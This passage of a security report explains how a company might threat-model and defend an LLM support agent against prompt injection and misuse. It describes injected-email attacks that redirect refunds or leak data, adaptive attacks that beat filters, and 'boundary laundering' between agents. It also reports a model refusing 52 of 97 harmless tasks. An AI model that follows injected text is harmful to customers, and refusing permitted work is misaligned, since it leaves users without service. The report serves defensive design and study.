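| Response under Microsoft's rule | An automatic check on every refund | A plan for people to review and contain a suspected leak |

The wrong refunds cost Fabrikam $400 on an ordinary day, which it can budget for. The leak would cost 750 times as much at once, and the money wouldn't restore the customers' privacy. The one-in-a-million figure is also the least reliable in the table. Fabrikam can't measure something so rare, and an attacker who found a working email could make leaks far more common overnight.

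Microsoft's example supports counting failures properly rather than putting impact first. A team that multiplies impact by the number of failures expected in a year, instead of by the probability of failure in one interaction, won't overlook the 2,000 daily failures. The better reason to put impact first is that likelihood estimates are so poor, as OWASP's conflicting evidence suggests.

The rule is hard to apply, though, because a team can't treat every severe threat first. SQL injection, a compromised package and indirect prompt injection could all expose Fabrikam's customer records, and the rule doesn't determine which to tackle first. Almost any threat can also look catastrophic if someone imagines a long enough chain of events. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of 198 papers on attacks and defences, grades threats by severity because resources are limited.

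Likelihood and effort therefore still have to serve as tie-breakers. A parameterised query takes little work and reliably stops the SQL injection, so Fabrikam should write it first, even if the prompt injection worries the team more. Microsoft's requirement that every threat have an explicit response plan is easier to follow than its order of priority, because the plan for a severe but unlikely threat may be just a page with a name and a telephone number. The rule is most useful for keeping teams from dismissing a threat because someone has called it unlikely.

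### Why a technique has no fixed severity

Security teams commonly compare the severity of flaws using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates each from 0 to 10. An assessor records how an attacker reaches the system, how difficult the attack is, what access the attacker needs and whether a user has to take part. The assessor then rates the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Version 4.0 rates this damage separately for the flawed system and for other systems that the attacker can reach through it. Scores of 9.0 or above are Critical, 7.0 to 8.9 are High, 4.0 to 6.9 are Medium, and anything lower is Low.

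CVSS works best for a specific flaw in a specific product, but prompt injection is a technique whose consequences depend on what the model can do. Moia and colleagues therefore sort threats by both severity and the kind of system affected, and they consider design choices such as where the prompt's text comes from and which resources the model can use.

In two worked examples from OWASP's scoring guide for AI agents, an attacker uses prompt injection against an assistant on the internet, yet the scores are far apart.

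| | Agent with programming tools | Assistant that only provides information |
|---|---|---|
| The attack | Injected instructions make the agent infect internal systems | A long series of messages gradually changes the assistant's goal |
| Difficulty | Low | High |
| Damage | Severe, and it spreads to other systems | Some inaccurate answers |
| CVSS score | 9.4 (Critical) | 2.1 (Low) |

A single score for "prompt injection" would be badly wrong for at least one of them. A score for Fabrikam's agent would also go out of date. An injected email can now redirect a refund. Once the refund service pays only the account that paid for the order, the same email will do much less harm, even though the model is just as easy to fool. Assessors can also disagree about the same flaw in the same product, as Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database did over EchoLeak.

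### OWASP's scoring system for agents

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) tries to account for the deployment by adding to the CVSS score. Version 0.8 dates from March 2026, according to Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. The assessor works through four steps:

1. Score the flaw with CVSS 4.0.
2. Give the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors and add them up. The factors include its freedom to act without approval, the power of its tools, its memory, how hard its decisions are to trace, and its ability to change its own code or settings.
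3. Calculate the uplift, which is (10 − CVSS score) × (factor total ÷ 10) × a threat multiplier. The multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical.
4. Add the uplift to the CVSS score, and multiply the result by 1 for weak or absent defences, 0.83 for partial ones or 0.67 for strong ones.

For the assistant that gives inaccurate answers, the factors add up to 6.5. The uplift is (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 5.0. With no defences, this raises the flaw's score from 2.1 (Low) to 7.1 (High). OWASP treats an uplift this large as a sign that most of the risk comes from how the company has deployed the agent. It recommends restricting the agent's freedom, tools or memory, because fixing the underlying flaw wouldn't reduce the risk much.

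This is sensible advice, and the factors make good questions for a design review, but the score itself is less convincing. Before any reduction for defences, the formula moves every CVSS score a fraction of the way towards 10, and that fraction depends only on the agent and the threat multiplier. With a factor total of 6.5 and a working demonstration, even the most trivial flaw scores at least 6.3, so the whole CVSS scale is compressed into the range from 6.3 to 10. Seven of OWASP's ten worked examples come out Critical and the other three High, whereas CVSS alone rates three Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low. A team already struggling to choose between severe threats would have more threats rated severe.

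The score also depends on individual judgements. OWASP gives the inaccurate assistant a full point for modifying itself, because its goal changes during the conversation. Yet under the guide's criteria, a full point is only for agents that can alter their tools or control flow, or write and run code. Agents that can update only their own prompts or settings get half a point. With half a point, the final score would be 6.7 and the flaw would be rated Medium.

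OWASP acknowledges that its scores rank risks without measuring the distance between them, so nobody should average them or treat 9.7 as worse than 9.4. Yet the formula adds the ten factors as if each half point meant the same amount of risk. OWASP also says that it chose the 0.67 for strong defences provisionally, by consensus, and intends to test it against experience. For now, a defence that has proved effective under realistic attack can reduce a score by no more than a third.

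OWASP is working on a companion method that uses decision trees to help a team decide how to act on a finding. That may suit Fabrikam better than a decimal score. Its team could ask whether the agent can move money or disclose records without approval, and whether an outsider's text can reach the agent. If both answers are yes, the threat needs work now, whether it scores 8.6 or 9.2.

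## Which defences does the threat model call for, and how well do they hold?

Some defences against prompt injection, such as training, filters and markers around outside content, make a model less likely to follow an attacker's text. Others, such as permissions, isolation and checks in ordinary code, limit what a hijacked model can do. Fabrikam's support agent needs both kinds, but only the second can serve as a boundary in its threat model.

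A boundary has to hold for every input. If the refund service pays only the account that paid for the order, no wording in an email can change where the money goes. A filter that catches 95% of hostile emails can't guarantee this, because an attacker can keep rewriting an email until it gets through. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, calls 95% "very much a failing grade" in web security. Fabrikam can use a filter so that fewer attacks reach the model, but it should design the rest of the system as if the filter had missed one.

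Ordinary code can fail too, as Microsoft's browser rule did in EchoLeak. But once a developer fixes the mistake, an attacker can't exploit it again just by rewording the attack.

### Twelve published defences

The best-known evidence against relying on the model comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. They tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The original tests had used fixed lists of known attacks, or attack software not tailored to the defence. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, using several automated methods and an online competition with more than 500 participants.

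| Type of defence | Number | How it works | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 3 | Marks text, repeats the user's request or adds protective wording | Above 95% |
| Training | 3 | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% to 100% |
| Filtering | 4 | A separate model screens what goes in or comes out | Above 90% for three, 71% for the fourth |
| Hidden checks | 2 | Runs a test that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about | One failed every time; the other failed 76% of the time, or 95% against an attacker who knew how it worked |

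One of the trained models let through 2% of attacks on a standard test, but 96% once the attacks were tailored to it. The low score showed only that the model could resist the attacks in that test. On a selected set of scenarios, human competitors collectively broke every defence, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

These percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues tested each one the way its original paper did and chose the attack they thought most likely to work. They also assumed the attacker had plenty of computing power, and let the automated attacker see how confident each filter was. Someone emailing Fabrikam would see much less. The study therefore shows that a determined attacker can break these defences, but not how often an ordinary one would. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

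None of the 12 defences limits a model's permissions, so the study doesn't show how well permissions hold.

### Newer tests

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences, including four that restrict what the agent can do. Its attacker is closer to one Fabrikam might face. He doesn't know which defence is in place, learns only whether an injection worked, and has six rounds to improve it.

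The filters held up better than they had against the attacks by Nasr and colleagues, but much worse than standard tests suggested. On GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, a filter called PIGuard stopped every standard attack but let through 28% of the adapted ones. PIGuard and another filter also cut the agents' success on ordinary tasks by a quarter to a half, because they removed text the agents needed.

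Defences that restrict actions generally did better. Progent, which limits the agent to tool calls that fit the user's request, let through 7.7% of adapted attacks on the same model and lowered ordinary performance by at most 7 percentage points. DRIFT, which partly relies on a language model to judge whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task, let through only 6.4% of adapted attacks, but that was more than twice its rate for standard attacks.

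Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeed more often when the user lets outside text decide more of what the agent does. They compared requests that specify the action, such as paying a particular bill, with requests to do whatever a document says. With no defence, standard attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time when the document determined the action, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for two kinds of more specific request. Fabrikam's agent is in the riskiest group because its job is to do what customers' emails ask.

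*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (April 2026) supports this. An adaptive attacker made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from nine set-ups, and every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held was a check in the application's code, which examined each response before delivery and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Fabrikam could use such a check to stop its agent from sending out an access key, because code can search for an exact string. The check would be less able to catch a customer's complaint retold in different words.

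Newer models still need such checks. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) reports that the strongest adaptive attackers still succeed against even the most robust models.

### Three rules applied to one mail assistant

If Fabrikam can't rely on the model to resist an injection, it has to decide what the agent should be allowed to do while reading strangers' emails. Three simple rules can help.

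Willison advises against combining, in one agent, access to private data, exposure to content an attacker could control, and any means of sending data out. An attacker can make an agent with all three steal data. Even an image, as in EchoLeak, or a link shown to the user could be enough to send the data out. People who connect tools through the Model Context Protocol can combine these without noticing, and GitHub's MCP server had all three in a single tool.

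Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) adapts Willison's idea. Within one session, an agent may have no more than two of these properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three requires human approval or another reliable check. The rule covers more than data theft. If Fabrikam stopped its agent from sending anything out, an attacker could no longer steal data through an injected email but could still trigger a refund. The rule counts a refund as a change, so it would need approval.

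The third rule, which David C of the NCSC recommends, is to drop a model's privileges to those of whoever supplied the text it is processing.

| Rule | What Fabrikam could do | What it would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Willison's three capabilities | Have the agent draft replies for employees to send | Automatic answers, including at night |
| | Or remove its access to customer records | Any answer about a particular order |
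| Meta's Rule of Two | Require approval for every reply and refund | Any case settled without an employee |
| | Or accept emails only from trusted senders | Service to the general public |
| Privilege drop | Give the agent only the rights of the customer whose email it is reading | Exceptions to policy, and comparisons with other customers' cases |

The privilege-drop rule suits Fabrikam best. Customers can already see their own orders and request refunds on the website, so a customer who hijacks the agent gains little. Fabrikam can enforce the rule with delegated tokens, provided it has established who sent the email. A stranger's message should give the agent no access to anyone's records.

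If a customer forwards an email from someone else, hidden text in it could get the agent to act with the customer's rights. To follow the rule strictly, Fabrikam would have to limit the agent to the rights of the least trusted author, and the agent might then be unable to look up the order.

Meta warns that its rule doesn't cover mistakes by the agent, excessive privileges or false statements in its replies.

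### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, the design by Debenedetti and colleagues that David C cites, lets an agent handle outside text without that text changing its plan. It uses two language models and an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs the plan. Suppose a Fabrikam manager asks the agent to summarise this week's refund complaints and send the summary to the finance director.

1. The planning model receives the manager's request and descriptions of the tools, but none of the complaints. It writes a short program that fetches the complaints, gets a summary and emails it to the director.
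2. The interpreter runs the program. It fetches the complaints and attaches tags that record where they came from and who may read them.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the complaints and writes the summary. The interpreter carries the tags over to it.
4. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the tags against Fabrikam's policy. In this case, customers' data may go only to employees.
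5. The director is an employee, so the interpreter sends the summary.

Hidden text in a complaint can distort the summary, but it can't add a sixth step, because the program already exists. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains why the tags are also necessary. If the manager had asked the agent to send the summary to an address mentioned in one of the complaints, an attacker could supply his own address without changing the program, and the policy check would have to stop the email.

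This protection makes the agent less flexible. The planning model has to write code for tool results it hasn't seen, so developers must describe the format of those results in advance. *ToolFence* (2026) found that CaMeL is also significantly slower than simple prompts and filters, because its programs are usually longer than an ordinary tool request.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured CaMeL's security and usefulness in systems where several agents work together. It tested five models without any data policies, so the results cover only the protection of the plan. Ilia Shumailov co-wrote both this paper and the original CaMeL paper.

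| | Without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average attack success | 12.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this may reflect the attacks used in the test. On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, so it may shrink as models improve at planning. Ma and colleagues also found CaMeL the most effective of their ten defences overall, but it caused the largest loss of ordinary performance on four of their five models.

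### Six simpler designs

A company can also protect an agent by giving it a narrower job. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. The paper describes six ways to achieve this, and CaMeL is an example of the fifth.

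| Pattern | Example with mail or customer service | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list, such as "send a link to the last order", and never sees the result | Get it to pick the wrong item |
| Plan, then execute | The agent decides to read today's calendar and email it to the boss before it opens the calendar | Change what the email says |
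| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice | Get his own file counted as an invoice |
| Dual model | One model plans; another, without tools, reads outside text and stores its answers where the planner can't see them | Change a stored answer, such as an address |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program before any outside text arrives | Change the data that the program handles |
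| Context minimisation | The system turns a customer's question into a database query, then deletes the question before composing the answer | Influence which query runs |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend the action selector and context minimisation for a customer service chatbot, and the planning patterns and the dual model for an email and calendar assistant. Fabrikam's support agent does some of both jobs. It could use an action selector for common questions about parcels and returns, and pass unusual cases to employees. Customers with unusual problems would wait longer, but an injected email could trigger only actions Fabrikam had already judged safe.

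Google's Chrome browser uses some of these ideas. The main model in its agent reads web pages and plans actions, which leaves it open to injection. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, checks each proposed action against the user's goal. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, says that the dual-model pattern and CaMeL partly inspired the critic. Google Cloud also describes the critic as part of Chrome's auto browse feature.

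The critic receives information about the action but not the web page, so an attacker can't instruct it directly through text on the page. This separation is looser than in CaMeL, where the planner never reads outside content. The critic is also still a model and can misjudge an action. Google therefore also limits the agent to websites relevant to the task and restricts web addresses written by the model to known public ones, which makes it harder to hide stolen data in an address. Parker doesn't report how often attacks succeed.

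### Agents that instruct other agents

The few attacks that got past CaMeL in Peters-Gill and colleagues' test all exploited its trust in the agent's user. When several agents work together, that user may be another agent.

In one demonstration, the first agent fetched a list of job applicants from a database, a coordinating agent summarised it, and a third sent the summary to a colleague. An instruction hidden in the database ended up in the summary and reached the third agent as part of its user's request. That agent also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering". They prove that, under mild assumptions, the vulnerability exists in any such hierarchy of two or more agents if at least one tool returns untrusted data.

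Making agents pass instructions and data to each other separately closed the gap. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. After this change, none of the 949 attempted attacks on each model succeeded, but ordinary performance fell by another 3.2 points on average.

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested a different set of defences on six agents that analysed financial documents. They ran 50 attacks on each of 14 attack routes, and the defences reduced the overall attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%.

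| How the attack arrives | Routes | Success before | Success with all four defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's input | 3 | 19% | 3.8% |
| Tool results | 4 | 43% | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 4 | 31% | 1.2% |
| Manipulation of the coordinating agent | 3 | 28% | 3.4% |

The four defences were signed messages, screening of everything that enters or leaves an agent, tools restricted by role, and monitoring for unusual communication. Restricting tools stopped every attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role, but on its own it lowered the success rate of attacks through tool results only from 43% to 34%. Screening lowered it to 9.5%. Much of the improvement against attacks through tool results, the most dangerous route, therefore came from the screening classifier, a kind of defence that adaptive attackers have repeatedly beaten.

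The signing result is also hard to explain. A signature proves which agent sent a message, but a hijacked agent can still sign its own messages. Paul and Nandy credit signing with blocking three of the four attack routes that use messages. If the fourth had kept its original success rate of 28%, the average across the four would be at least 7%, but they report 2.8%.

The headline figure doesn't quite match the table either, since the results for the 14 routes average about 3.2%. Two researchers tested one system, with models from 2024 and a fixed set of attacks, and they acknowledge that adaptive attackers may do better. The results support layering defences, but Fabrikam shouldn't expect its own rate to be 4.2%.

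### Defences against misuse

Separating instructions from data doesn't stop the dishonest manager or the lying customer, because each gives his own instructions. Fabrikam and its model's provider have to look at who is asking and how that person behaves over time.

Account checks make it harder for someone to return after a ban. If a new account needs only an email address, a banned user can be back in minutes. Requiring identity documents slows them down, but it also turns away honest people who don't have the documents or won't share them, and it leaves the provider holding documents that thieves want. Deleting the documents after the check reduces the risk of theft.

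Usage monitoring can detect both misuse and injection. David C advises logging enough to spot suspicious activity, which could include the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls. Attackers usually need several attempts to refine an injection, so a series of failed tool calls may be the first sign of an attack.

But a full log of Fabrikam's agent would contain every customer's email and every record the agent looked up, so a thief could steal the log instead of the database, and employees could snoop in it. Fabrikam could keep the list of tool calls for a year, delete the full text after a month, and record who reads either one.

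Monitoring also produces false alarms. Paul and Nandy's screening classifier wrongly flags 2.3% of harmless content, and they describe a typical job as involving 15 messages between agents. If the rate applies to each message and the errors are independent, an honest job has about a 30% chance of triggering at least one false alarm (1 − 0.977^15).

Models can also refuse too often even without a separate filter. Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks in a test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, who suspect that the model associated the test environment with attacks. It may therefore refuse less often in normal use.

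Rate limits cap the damage without requiring anyone to identify the culprit. If Fabrikam's automatic refunds usually come to $3,000 a day, it could have an employee review any refunds beyond a daily total of $5,000. A fraudster with stolen accounts could then take at most $5,000 a day from automatic refunds. But after a faulty batch of products, honest customers would also reach the limit and have to wait.

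Tiered access gives more freedom to people with a stronger claim to it. OpenAI and Anthropic use it for professional security work. Fabrikam could pay refunds automatically to customers with two years of ordinary purchases and have employees review other customers' requests. Honest new customers would wait longer, and old accounts would become more attractive to steal.

### Tool policies and human approval

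Under a default-deny policy, the agent can do only what a rule allows. Fabrikam can put the rules in the tool dispatcher, where text in an email can't change them.

| Requested action | Rule |
|---|---|
| Search the customer database | Allow only the record of the customer whose email the agent is handling |
| Pay a refund | Allow up to $200, and only to the account that paid for the order |
| Send a reply | Allow only to the address on that customer's record, without links or images from the model |
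| Anything else | Refuse |

These rules have to cover the details of each call, because a general permission to "send email" would let the agent send the customer list to a stranger. The last row matters when someone adds a tool. For example, a new function for printing return labels stays unavailable until the team has decided who may receive a label and who pays for it.

An independent test of Progent gives this approach some support. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), standard attacks on an open model succeeded 4.2% of the time and adaptive ones 2.6%. The test was small and hasn't been peer reviewed. The adaptive attacks may have been weak, or the difference may be due to chance. The same paper notes that other researchers found such policies hard to assign and too restrictive in realistic tasks.

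A system can require human approval for actions that are too risky to allow automatically but too useful to forbid. Chrome's agent asks for confirmation before it visits banking or medical sites and before it signs in with a saved password. It is also designed to pause before it makes a purchase or sends a message.

Frequent approval requests weaken this check, as NIST warns, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues raise the same concern about tired or overloaded reviewers. If Fabrikam required approval for 1,000 replies a day and each took 30 seconds to check, the work would take more than eight hours. An employee under that pressure would soon approve most replies after only a glance.

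Fabrikam would do better to ask for approval only when the policy can't settle the matter, such as a refund above $200 or one for a customer whose card has expired. The staff console should then show the amount, the order and the receiving account from Fabrikam's own records. If the employee sees only the model's explanation, an injected email that alters the explanation can mislead the employee too.

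### Accepting what remains

David C says that the people who own the risk need to know that some of it will remain. Once Fabrikam has chosen its defences, it should therefore write down what could still go wrong and have someone accept it by name. An entry for the support agent might look like this:

| Item | Fabrikam's record |
|---|---|
| Threat | Hidden text in a customer's email redirects the agent |
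| Defences | Default-deny tool policy, refunds only to the original account, daily limit, filter on incoming mail |
| What can still happen | The customer gets a refund that he doesn't deserve, or the agent sends him a false statement |
| Largest direct loss | $200 per automatic refund and $5,000 a day |
| Accepted by | The finance director, until a review in six months |
| Earlier review if | Fabrikam changes the model, tools, data sources or refund limits |

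The record includes the filter, but the loss figures would be the same if every hostile email got through, so the finance director can accept them without guessing how persuasive an attacker might be. She should know before she signs, though, that the cost of a false statement is harder to cap, because a customer might rely on it.

She can accept a loss of Fabrikam's money, but she has less standing to accept a risk to customers' privacy. Suppose the support team wants the agent to search all customers' complaints for similar cases while it reads a new email. That would be useful, but hidden text in the email could make the agent put another customer's address in its reply. An employee could check every reply, but that would bring back the eight hours of approvals. If Fabrikam can't find a narrower design, such as a search that returns only the number of similar complaints, it should drop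 the feature and have employees search instead.
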